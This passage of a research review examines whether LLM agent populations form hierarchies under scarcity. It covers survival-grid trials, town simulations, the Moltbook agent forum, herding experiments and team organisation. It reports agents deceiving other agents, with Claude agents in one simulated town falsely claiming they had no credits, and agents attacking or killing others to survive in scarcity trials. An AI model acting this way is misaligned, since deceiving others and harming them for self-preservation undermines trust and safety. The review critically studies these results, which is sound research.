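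The earlier calculation shows that random agents would produce a sovereign under the original rules. If agents still submitted at the same rate but each subordinate had a 10 percent chance of leaving each day, the population would hover around four subordinates and five independent agents. With four subordinates, an average of 0.4 would leave per day, which equals the average number who submit. One sovereign would rule all eight other agents only about 3 percent of the time.

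| | Random agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent submission | Always a sovereign eventually | A sovereign in all four baseline runs |
| Revocable submission | A sovereign about 3% of the time in this example | Not tested |

If LLM agents stayed under one sovereign much more often than random agents when they were free to leave, their choices would have to be part of the explanation. Comparing who rules in each version would also help. A random agent is as likely to concede to a weak robber as to a strong one, so if the sovereign is usually the strongest agent only in the LLM version, the LLM agents are choosing whom to obey.

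*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares LLM agents with agents that follow fixed rules for producing and attacking, using the same game and starting resources. All the rule-based agents in a run follow the same rule, so researchers can trace differences between runs to the rule. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that observing a pattern does not show which rule produced it. The paper instead changes the suspected cause, measures the effect, and checks whether the effect holds across models and wordings. Applying this method to Dai and colleagues' world would include removing the advice about when to concede and replacing "superior" and "subordinate" with neutral labels.

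Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the simulation with newer models. *The Energy Society* adopts the simulation's simple way of giving agents a memory, but studies cooperation in a different simulated world. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven et al. (2025) repeated a related resource-sharing simulation and found that older models benefited significantly from having limits spelled out, while newer ones coped better when limits were only implied.

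A newer model might therefore pay more attention to submission being permanent. It could refuse to concede at all, or concede on the first day to avoid fights it expects to lose. Under Dai and colleagues' rules, a single sovereign would emerge unless at least two agents kept refusing to concede.

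## Whether scarcity leads to hierarchy or to something else

Most experiments that put AI agents under pressure have no rule that makes submission permanent. In these experiments, populations fought, shared, split into factions, died out or governed themselves by vote, and none of the studies reports a lasting ruler. This is weaker evidence against the conflict position than it seems, because some experiments varied scarcity and others let agents command one another, but none did both.

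### Agents that run out of food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, agents move around a grid and collect energy. Moving costs 2 units, staying put costs 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can message their neighbours, give them energy, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal, not even survival, and it offers no way to submit to another agent.

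To create extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They tested eight models, all now old, both with the standard prompt and with a version that added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the proportion of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
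|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper concludes that some models have genuine survival instincts, partly because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game. But each condition had only six trials. GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the game framing and in one with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The paper also states that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it counts among the larger ones, never attacked.

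The conflict position would not predict a ruler here, because killing a victim with no food source yields up to 20 units and keeping it alive yields nothing. By Olson's reasoning, the stronger agent should kill it. The researchers also ran larger populations with food, in which GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Those runs differed from the two-agent trials in crowding as well as food, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of scarcity.

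Another test in the paper bears on whether agents fear death, which is the reason Hobbes gives for submitting. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it led through poison, four models complied in only a third of the trials. Fear of dying could explain the drop, but so could the prompt's warning that an agent stepping on poison would die soon. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also have turned back because it expected to die before reaching it.

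In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues varied scarcity in a similar world. They started with 50 GPT-4o-mini agents, set the average sugar per square at six levels between 0.5 and 3, and ran each level ten times. On the smallest grid, the population shrank almost three times as fast at the lowest sugar level as at the highest.

The agents attacked more readily when they had more sugar than their target, although they could not see how much the target had. Moroni and colleagues call this combat rationality. A simpler explanation is that agents attacked when their own stores were large, which would usually mean they had more than their target. GPT-4o-mini never attacked in the two-agent trials, which used a different prompt, so the prompt may also matter. The prompt in this simulation included the statement that the more agents differed from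 a neighbour in an inherited number, the more aggressive both would be. The size of that difference explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in attacks, but mentioning aggression at all may have made attacking seem normal. The loser of a fight always dies in this simulation, so the winner cannot go on to dominate it.

### Tokens as the means of survival

*The Energy Society* charges agents for thinking. Its five agents run on small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each use of a model costs

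energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(billions of parameters)

Producing 4,000 tokens uses 120 units of energy on the smallest models and 180 on the largest. Each round, an agent can answer an exam question worth 200, 500 or 800 units, donate energy, or do nothing. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. Only a donation from another agent can revive an agent that has run out of energy. Before choosing, the agents recommend actions to one another, but they don't have to follow the advice.

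To test scarcity, the researchers cut the number of questions per round from twelve to six and ran each version five times. When agents competed, the three small models stayed active for all 30 rounds in both versions, while the two large ones always ran out of resources. The paper concludes that scarcity does not cause collapse. But each agent can attempt only one question per round, so six questions are still enough for five agents. The cut mainly reduced the number of highest-reward questions from four to two, which is mild scarcity.

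The paper has a stronger test of pressure, though that test was meant to study model size. Removing the energy charge for size halved the energy each token used for the smallest models and cut it to a third for the largest. After that, no agent ran out of energy, and donations stopped. With the charge in place, agents told to maximize the group's energy had donated often, mostly to revive the two large models, and donations made up 29 percent of one small model's actions. Agents told to maximize their own energy never donated in either version. Pressure therefore led agents to help each other when they shared a goal, but otherwise had little effect on how they treated each other.

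A donor could in principle become a patron, because only another agent can revive one that has run out of energy. However, the rules give donors no way to require anything in return, and giving used up the donor's own energy. The most generous agent never ran out when it was competing, but it ran out in two of the five runs when it was cooperating.

Agents could gain authority only by giving advice. Competing agents more often steered several others towards the same question while avoiding it themselves, and they sometimes asked for donations. When the researchers added a cheap way to sabotage questions, only one agent used it, four times. The paper reports how often agents followed each other's advice, but not whether they increasingly followed the same agent, which would have been a sign of authority.

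### Seven agents and too few places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the physicist Neil Johnson studies agents that compete for places, such as cars that need a charging point. The key variable is the ratio of capacity to population, which is 2/7, or 0.29, when seven cars share two charging points. Johnson varied the number of places from one to six. The agents don't spend resources to keep running and cannot die, so the pressure comes only from competition.

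Each round, every agent either tries to get a place or holds back. If more agents try than there are places, the system is overloaded, and those who tried lose a point while those who held back gain one. Otherwise, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one.

A very small language model forecasts the next round's demand from the latest numbers, and the program turns the forecast into a probability that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, which determines how far it follows the forecast. If the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of room, an agent with p = 1 tries 70 percent of the time and an agent with p = 0 tries 30 percent of the time. In the more complex versions, p changes with experience. The most complex version adds groups. An agent that loses loyalty to its group moves to the one whose members' dispositions are closest to its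 own. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent on its own.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the ratio matters. If exactly one group of three tries each round and the seventh agent tries half the time, demand is always three or four. The comparison is with seven independent agents, each trying with a probability equal to the ratio.

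| Places | Ratio | Overload with independent agents | Overload with two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 0% |

The groups do badly until there are four places, enough for three agents and the loner, and then they do very well. Johnson's results are less extreme but change at a similar point. Below about 0.5 places per agent, independent agents cause the fewest overloads, and above that the more complex populations do better. Even with two places, groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with learning agents without groups, because opposing groups keep all seven agents from rushing in at once.

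The comparison is somewhat unfair to the complex agents because the program sets the independent agents' probability using the true capacity, which no other agent knows. The abstract describes the groups as forming spontaneously, but the rules for joining and leaving them are part of the program. Johnson accepts that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups without those rules.

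The groups have no leaders. Some agents scored much better than others, but not necessarily because they had first claim on the resource. When there was only one place, agents in groups that followed the forecast won 84 percent of rounds, while 92 percent of rounds were overloaded. Only agents that hold back win an overloaded round, so at least nine in ten of these wins must have come from staying away.

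### Five towns under the same pressure

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more ways to gain power. It describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. In each of four towns, one model controlled all the agents, and the fifth used a mix of models. All the researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells agent technology to businesses. They recommend using software to block forbidden actions rather than relying on a model's training, so they may have a commercial interest in showing that training is not enough.

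The published figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times, without giving a number, and got consistent overall outcomes. That consistency makes luck a less likely explanation for the differences between towns.

Credits are the scarce resource. Agents constantly lose energy and need credits to recharge, and each starts with three. Every few days, agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A proposal that wins 70 percent of the votes at the town hall can redistribute credits or punish or delete an agent, so a large enough coalition could take control by voting together.

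The table combines figures from the paper with crime totals that Angelo reports for the single-model towns.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Gini of credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | – |

The Grok and Gemini towns both had roughly 46 crimes a day, but only the Gemini town survived. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, and the Gemini agents committed 683 in fifteen. The Gemini total includes 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts, according to the trade publication Verdict, yet no Gemini agent died. Agents die only if they run out of energy or the town votes to delete them, so the number of crimes cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The GPT-5-mini town had hardly any crime, and Angelo reports that its agents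 forgot to prioritize their own survival.

Wealth became unequal in all three towns with survivors, although all agents started with the same number of credits. The mixed town's Gini of 0.59 understates its inequality, because the paper counts only the three surviving agents, and the highest possible Gini for a group that small is 0.67. The richest of the three must have held nearly nine-tenths of the credits.

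Akkil and colleagues report no takeover by an agent or a coalition in any town, but none of their eleven indicators measures whose proposals pass or whom the others obey. In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. If two or three agents wrote most of the proposals, such agreement could be a form of authority. The researchers have released the voting records, so others could check this.

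Some Claude agents responded to scarcity by lying. In 18 verified cases, more than in any other town, an agent that still had credits to spend told others that it had none and would shut down unless someone sent it one. This kind of lying was the main form of competition in the Claude town, which was the most peaceful, and a count of violence alone would have missed it.

The agents were also unequal in some respects from the start, because each had a different role. One role's prompt suggests using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". All agents have a need for influence, and the shared prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, while warning that violence is a crime. Some of the conflict may come from the wording of the prompts, as in Dai and colleagues' simulation. The study had no town with plentiful credits, so it cannot show how much of the fighting,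 lying or inequality was due to scarcity.

Results from the mixed town suggest that an agent's companions affect how often it commits crimes. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of actions in the Grok town, but only 0.4 percent of the actions of the three Grok agents in the mixed one. The Claude agents' rate rose slightly, from zero to 0.04 percent. With so few agents of each kind, one unusual agent could change these rates considerably. Two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the mixed town's crimes.

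### Institutions that cost too much

Tran describes a society of 23 agents called EMERGENCE. It was a separate project from Emergence World, but its agents ran on the same model as that project's Claude town. The agents had to spend a currency called Spark, which lost value over time, to take part in public life. Over 150 cycles, they set up a constitutional government with protections for minorities and passed four amendments. Then resources ran down until the agents could no longer afford to participate, and the institutions collapsed. Eighteen of the 23 agents went dormant.

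Currency decay alone could not have caused this, because the program rounds each loss down to a whole unit. At a decay rate of 5 percent per cycle, for example, a balance below 20 loses nothing. An agent could therefore have stayed active indefinitely by doing nothing, and every agent that went dormant had spent its own last units. Tran shows that resting was the best choice for each individual agent, since any spending on institutions helped everyone but cost only the spender.

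Scarcity is a problem for the idea that groups can hold hierarchy down, because meetings, votes and monitoring all use resources. If a shortage leaves too little for them, a population may lose its defences against a ruler just when fighting becomes more likely. The population could also save resources by rewarding one agent for governing, as in Hooper and colleagues' model. Tran's society collapsed, but this was a single run. Tran finds the result consistent with five different theories of institutions, so it does little to help choose between them.

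In Emergence World, ten agents kept a government going for 15 days, while most of a population of 23 running on the same model went dormant in another economy. The two worlds differ in too many ways to attribute the different outcomes to scarcity, but the model alone does not determine whether self-government lasts.

### Selfish strategies without rulers

Scarcity could also change a population by determining which agents people keep using. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with 512 users, each with an AI assistant. They asked three models to write both selfish strategies and strategies meant to benefit the group for three games, and then to turn each strategy into code. The assistants ran this code in groups of 4 or 64. After several games, each user looked at another user's results and decided whether to adopt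 that user's model and attitude (selfish or group-minded). The chance of switching was 50 percent if both had done equally well and rose to at most 73 percent if the other had done much better.

One of the games shows why selfishness spreads. Each assistant has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. As in Hooper and colleagues' model, the whole group shares the benefit of each contribution, which here is two units. A contributor gets back 0.5 units from its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Within any group, those who keep their unit end up with one unit more than those who contribute.

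Contributors can still do better on average if they often end up in the same group. Suppose half of all assistants are selfish. Then one in eight groups of four contains only one kind of assistant, and users can see that the all-contributing groups earn more. A group of 64 almost never contains only one kind, so the selfish assistants in it look more successful. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is scaled from 0, the worst total the group could get, to 100, the best.

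| Game | Unselfish users, groups of 4 | Unselfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

In the disaster game with groups of 64, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini spread to 80 percent of users. When Willis and colleagues say that selfish strategies dominate, they are describing how common those strategies are. No user of the selfish version ranks above another, and once nearly everyone has adopted it, its users have hardly anyone left to exploit. The assistants are anonymous and cannot communicate, so they cannot single out a leader or a victim. The harvesting game has a stock that can run out, but the researchers did not vary how much the stock produced.

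Selection can therefore make a population more selfish and poorer without making it hierarchical. Selection might lead to hierarchy if the assistants could take control of one another and users preferred those that did, but these games do not allow that.

### The comparison nobody has made

Sorting the outcomes shows what is missing.

| Study | How agents could gain authority | Scarcity varied | Outcome |
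|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Permanent submission | No | Hierarchy |
| Two-agent survival trials | No direct way | No | Fighting, sharing or no change, depending on the model |
| Moroni and colleagues | No direct way | Six levels | Fighting |
| *The Energy Society* | Advice | Half as many jobs | Little social change, with donations if agents shared a goal |
| Johnson | No direct way | Six levels | Overload and factions |
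| Akkil and colleagues | Votes | No | Stable government, fighting or collapse, depending on the model |
| Tran | Shared institutions | No | Collapse |
| Willis and colleagues | No direct way | No | Spread of selfish strategies |

No population fully reached stable equality. The Claude town came closest, since everyone survived and could vote, but its wealth was unequal and nobody measured influence.

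None of these studies varied scarcity and measured hierarchy as the outcome, and neither did the studies that focus on hierarchy. Ji and colleagues measured authority but varied the agents' skills. Borah assigned the roles of boss and king. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) varied how much simulated animals differ at the start and how much their offspring mutate. The animals follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the rules already favour the strong, who lead more often, get more food and have more lasting influence through their offspring. Stable hierarchies appeared reliably only when mutations were large.

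Mao and Tino's measure would be useful in an experiment on scarcity because, unlike the Gini coefficient, it measures the direction of influence. They record who follows whom, give each individual a level, and calculate how far each link is from leading exactly one level up. The score is 0 if A always follows B and B always follows C. It is 1 if C also follows A equally often, because the three then form a circle with nobody on top.

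A change in supply can affect both how often agents go short and how much a ruler could take from them, so an experiment would also have to separate these effects. Suppose an agent eats 4 units of food a day and its daily harvest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Its average surplus is 1, and it falls short on 40 percent of days. If it eats 1 unit and the harvest ranges from 0 to 4, the average surplus is still 1, but it falls short on only 25 percent of days. Comparing these two worlds would isolate the effect of shortage. Doubling both harvest and consumption in the second world would double the surplus without changing how often agents go short.

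Agents in every version of the experiment should start with equal resources and identical prompts, and be free to start or stop following another agent. To distinguish obedience from taking good advice, researchers could count how often agents follow instructions that leave them worse off, such as handing over food or moving to a worse field. They could also end the scarcity halfway through. If the same agents still gave the orders afterwards, they would resemble the war leader in Carneiro's theory, who keeps his power after the fighting ends.

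To test the three positions against one another, researchers would also have to vary the work and the agents' ability to resist. If shortages led to obedience even where everyone could farm alone, this would favour the conflict position over the effort-saving one. If shortages led to less obedience once agents could see who was giving orders and refuse together, this would support the view that groups can suppress hierarchy.

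Such an experiment would need more runs than most of these studies had. *The Energy Society*, for example, had five. If lasting leaders emerged in 20 percent of runs with plentiful food and 50 percent with scarce food, researchers would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

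## Whether unequal attention and wealth become lasting authority

Moltbook is a public forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. A few accounts receive most of the upvotes, but there is little sign that the same accounts keep getting the most upvotes or that others obey them.

Many of Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it. The agent looks at the feed and may comment on a post or write one. Attention is scarce because no agent can read everything.

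### A few accounts with most of the upvotes

Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments that 15,083 active accounts wrote in the forum's first twelve days. Posting was moderately unequal across accounts (a Gini coefficient of 0.601), and upvotes were extremely unequal (0.992). The top 1 percent received 97 percent of all upvotes. The median was 9 upvotes, while one post received 886,840.

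Attention mostly flowed one way. When account A had commented on a post by B, B had also commented on a post by A only about 1 percent of the time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found 20 percent in the first three and a half days, but it also counted B's replies to A under B's own post, which Price and colleagues did not collect. Even 20 percent is low compared with the 30 to 70 percent that Holtz cites for some human social networks.

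Accounts that started posting earlier received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by the time of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes and the latest 1.9. A few accounts with extremely high totals inflate the first average, but the medians also differ, at 21 and 1. Early accounts had more time to collect votes and less competition, and their owners may have been more skilled, so Price and colleagues do not claim that early popularity caused later popularity.

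A larger dataset gives another reason to be careful with the figure of 0.992. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from a 40-day period that includes the same twelve days, and none had more than 7,858 upvotes. All their posts together had 3.2 million upvotes, whereas the averages in Price and colleagues' much smaller collection imply more than 4 million. The platform may have deleted the posts with the largest counts or corrected the numbers between the two collections. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, Price and colleagues' Gini falls to 0.837. Upvotes are still very unequal in the 40-day data, where the top 1 percent of accounts received 43.5 percent of them instead of 97 percent.

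The result also depends on what researchers count. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) counted comments and replies instead of upvotes and found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of them.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts and found many of the patterns seen in human online communities, including a few accounts producing much of the activity. Moltbook's inequality therefore does not need an explanation specific to AI agents.

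### Different accounts on top each day

Li and colleagues studied the same twelve days with a larger collection of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. For each day, they mapped who commented on whom and ranked the accounts by PageRank, a score that is higher for accounts whose commenters also attract comments. They counted the accounts above the largest gap between neighbouring scores as that day's leaders. Each day had fewer than ten leaders, and they changed from day to day. The top accounts' share of the total score also fell sharply after the first few days.

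Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking the agents for recommendations, for example of the most influential users. Fifteen received comments. Only one received comments that pointed to real accounts or posts, and those comments were inconsistent with one another.

These results are compatible with extreme inequality. Suppose that each day one of 100 accounts gets 901 upvotes and the others get one each. The Gini for each day is 0.89. If the same account gets the 901 upvotes every day, the Gini of the running total stays at 0.89. If a different account gets them each day, the Gini of the running total is still 0.81 after ten days and reaches 0 only after 100 days, when every account has had its turn. The Gini of a twelve-day total is therefore similar whether one account leads throughout or the lead keeps changing.

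The evidence that the lead kept changing is rough. Small changes in scores can move the largest gap, so an account could drop off the list of leaders without losing much attention. Li and colleagues also do not compare the turnover with what chance would produce. One account, eudaemon_0, received the most comments in their data and had the highest PageRank in Price and colleagues' data, so some accounts may have stayed prominent for longer than the daily lists suggest.

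Running totals are no better a test of persistence, because an account that goes viral once keeps its upvotes. In data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, the account with the most karma, Moltbook's reputation score, had 235,000 points but only four posts. They found almost no relationship between karma and activity, and concluded that the top accounts had not earned their karma by taking part. Weekly comparisons of leaders should therefore count only the new attention each account receives that week.

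### Problems with the data

Most accounts were not active long enough for such a test. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last action was about two and a half minutes, and nearly half of the accounts acted only once. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 53,809 accounts that acted at least five times over 40 days, and 92.7 percent of them took no action in the last two days. A leader may also disappear because its owner switched it off rather than because it lost to a rival.

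Researchers could avoid this problem by following only the leaders that keep posting. There are now enough long-lived accounts to try this, although not many. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit over several months, finds tens of thousands of accounts that lasted less than two weeks and only hundreds that lasted three months or more.

Some comments are also missing from the data because Moltbook's interface gave Price and colleagues at most 100 per post. The gaps are largest for the most popular posts, which makes leading accounts look less connected than they were and hides some mutual exchanges. The upvote counts are not affected.

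It is also unclear who controls the accounts. If one person ran fifty accounts that upvoted each other, the resulting inequality would not show agents drifting into hierarchy. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) finds that 66.1 percent of agents show at least one of four signs of coordinated puppet accounts, such as duplicated text or synchronized posts. Agents that work through the same checklist every half hour might trigger some of these signs without any coordination, so the true share could be much lower. The paper also treats the verified X accounts of 35.2 percent of agents as a sign of human operators. But Moltbook asks a human to confirm each new agent with a post on X, so a linked X account identifies the agent's owner, who may not write its posts.

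Rare events can also look unequal by chance. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 850,000 upvotes on 6.7 million comments, or one for every eight comments. If agents had scattered these votes at random, about 88 percent of comments would have received none, and the Gini coefficient would have been about 0.89. The actual share with no upvotes was 97.3 percent, so the votes were more concentrated than chance predicts, but a Gini of 0.89 alone would not have shown this. Posts received 2.4 upvotes on average, and random voting at that rate would give a Gini of about 0.35. The actual figure was about 0.78, so chance cannot explain most of the inequality between posts.

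### Brokers and followers

Some studies of Moltbook measure something closer to authority than upvotes. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days and measures how often each agent lies on the shortest path between two others. The top 1 percent of agents received 29 percent of all engagement but held 46 percent of these in-between positions. Such a position brings little power on a public forum, though, because anyone can read the original post.

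Followers are another possible sign of influence, because following an account is an ongoing choice rather than a reaction to a single post, as an upvote is. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds that a small minority of agents have most of the followers, and that agents with more karma tend to have more followers (a correlation of 0.43). The paper interprets this as agents choosing to follow accounts with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers. When a few accounts have thousands of times more karma than the rest, they can largely determine the correlation, so neither figure is much evidence about the typical agent.

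### How popularity feeds on itself

Attention can become unequal even among equally good options if people or agents prefer what is already popular. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally good songs start with one recommendation each, and every new agent recommends one of them with a probability equal to its share of recommendations so far. The first agent is equally likely to recommend either song, but the second is twice as likely to recommend the one the first chose. After thousands of agents, the shares have settled, because one more recommendation hardly changes them. The final shares depend on chance, and in half of all runs one song ends up with at least 75 percent.

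In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with people in an experiment called Music Lab. They divided visitors to a website into separate "worlds" with the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In most worlds, visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in those worlds, and it was harder to predict which songs would be most popular.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, published in October 2026, repeated the experiment with 13 language models. Each agent saw 48 titles of newly generated songs, chose four whose lyrics it wanted to read, and decided which of these to recommend. For each model, the researchers ran one world in which agents chose independently, eight in which agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and eight in which the list was also sorted by that number. The average Gini coefficient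 rose from 0.446 in the independent worlds to 0.706 when agents saw the counts and 0.794 when the list was also sorted.

| Population | Gini when choosing independently | Increase with counts shown | Increase with counts shown and list sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (5) | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Other models (8) | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |
| Humans in Music Lab | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |

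By this measure, the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were less affected than people, while the others were more affected. The comparison with people is loose, since the human participants listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. All 13 models are now old, and the more capable ones strayed less from their independent choices, so newer models may be harder to sway.

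Early choices had a lasting effect. In the sorted worlds of the small model Gemma 3 4B, a song's share among the first 30 agents predicted its share among all later agents almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998). Its popularity in the independent world was a poor predictor (0.118). For GPT-5, the two correlations were 0.889 and 0.815, so songs that were popular in the independent world still tended to win. Among people, popularity moved closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds as the experiment went on. The language models showed no such consistent correction, although it might have appeared in longer runs.

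A tighter limit on attention also seems to strengthen cumulative advantage. Each agent in the experiment could read only four songs. When the researchers raised the limit to twelve, the outcomes became more predictable and closer to the agents' independent choices, though the main patterns remained.

A similar experiment showed a smaller effect. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), ten populations of 100 agents chose from 114 research papers. The average Gini coefficient was 0.75 in the five populations without social information and 0.84 in the five with it, and the number of papers that anyone chose fell from about 75 to 53. Most of the inequality was therefore present even without social information.

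### From popularity to command

These experiments show how songs and papers become popular, but they don't directly test whether agents gain command over other agents. Each agent in the song experiment acted once, exchanged no messages, and gained nothing from recommending a hit early. Agents could see how many others had recommended a song, but not which ones.

The same process could matter if agents were choosing a coordinator instead of a song. If each newcomer joined the coordinator with the most followers, an early lead could decide who ended up in charge, even among identical agents. For that lead to become lasting authority, the followers would also have to obey the coordinator and keep obeying after they had seen how well it performed. The agents in the song experiment never had a chance to do this.

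On Moltbook, agents seem to have had little effect on one another. Li and colleagues compared what agents posted before and after commenting on someone else's post. The later posts moved no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Agents also did not write more of what had earned them upvotes. This is evidence that agents did not influence what others wrote about, but an agent could carry out another's request without changing its usual topics. In Holtz's data, 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates, but it is unclear from the data whether agents copied each other or their owners told them what to post.

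Wealth could turn into authority more easily than attention could, because a rich agent can pay others to obey, whereas agents can't spend upvotes. So far there is little evidence that this happens, and neither Ji and colleagues' simulation nor Akkil and colleagues' towns tested it properly. Luck alone can make some agents rich, so a test would have to check whether the same agents stay rich and whether others start following their instructions. If the others stopped obeying as soon as the money ran out, the rich agent would only have been hiring them, and would not have gained lasting authority.

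The clearest authority on Moltbook belongs to the company that runs it, which can direct thousands of agents without needing any followers, by editing the checklist in their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to identify six changes over the 40 days. New limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until the company made it a step in the checklist.

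## Whether agents with a shared task choose leaders

Teams with a shared task test the effort-saving position better than Moltbook does, because agents on Moltbook have no joint work and so little reason to follow anyone. If leaders save effort, teams should do better with one, and agents free to organize themselves should choose leaders and follow them. Most experiments test only the first prediction, because the researchers decide who leads.

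### A fixed order beat a coordinator

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organizing teams of 4 to 256 agents. The abstract gives a total of 25,000 tasks, though the paper's table of experiments adds up to 20,810. Dochkina tried eight methods and reports results for four:

- **Coordinator:** One agent reads the task and assigns a role to each of the others, which then work in parallel.
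- **Fixed order:** The agents work one after another. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits the task out.
- **Announced intentions:** All agents announce what they plan to do, then make a final choice after seeing the announcements.
- **Full autonomy:** All agents choose at the same time, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

A separate model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The answer's score is the sum of these four grades divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

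| Method | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Announced intentions | 0.510 | – |
| Full autonomy | 0.503 | – |

The fixed order beat full autonomy by 44 percent in the smaller teams and the coordinator by 14 percent in the larger ones. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, it beat the coordinator by about 12 percent.

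The coordinator still beat full autonomy by 27 percent. Dochkina attributes the autonomous teams' poor results to agents choosing the same roles, which a coordinator can prevent. Agents that could see what others had finished did better than both the coordinated and the fully autonomous teams.

The fixed order and the coordinator setup differ in two ways. In the fixed order, nobody assigns roles, and agents see one another's finished work. The coordinator assigns roles to agents that work at the same time, so they cannot see what the others have finished. To find out whether assigning roles does any harm, Dochkina would have to test a coordinator whose agents work in sequence.

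The fixed order is also slow. Sixteen agents take sixteen steps in a fixed order but two with a coordinator, one to assign the roles and one for everyone else to work. This is the time saving in Radner's argument. In the smaller teams, the fixed order led the coordinator by 13 percent, but by 7 percent on an index that also counts time and cost.

Dochkina argues that only strong models can organize themselves. In a separate test, Claude scored 3.5 percent higher when it chose its roles freely than when they were fixed, while GLM-5 scored 9.6 percent lower. But GLM-5 also chose its own roles when the agents worked in a fixed order, and it did better that way than under a coordinator. A weaker model may therefore need to see what the others have done more than it needs a coordinator.

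### What "spontaneous hierarchy" measured

Dochkina also reports "spontaneous hierarchy formation", measured by the longest chain of agents in which each depends on another. This length rose from 1.0 in groups of four to 2.0 in groups of 64, which Dochkina interprets as at most two layers of management. It was also higher for the hardest tasks (1.56) than for the easiest (1.22), although it was lowest for the second-easiest (1.06). In another series of experiments, it was 1.0 for every group size.

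One agent can depend on another without obeying it. For example, a planner that uses another agent's cost estimates depends on that agent, but neither gives the other orders.

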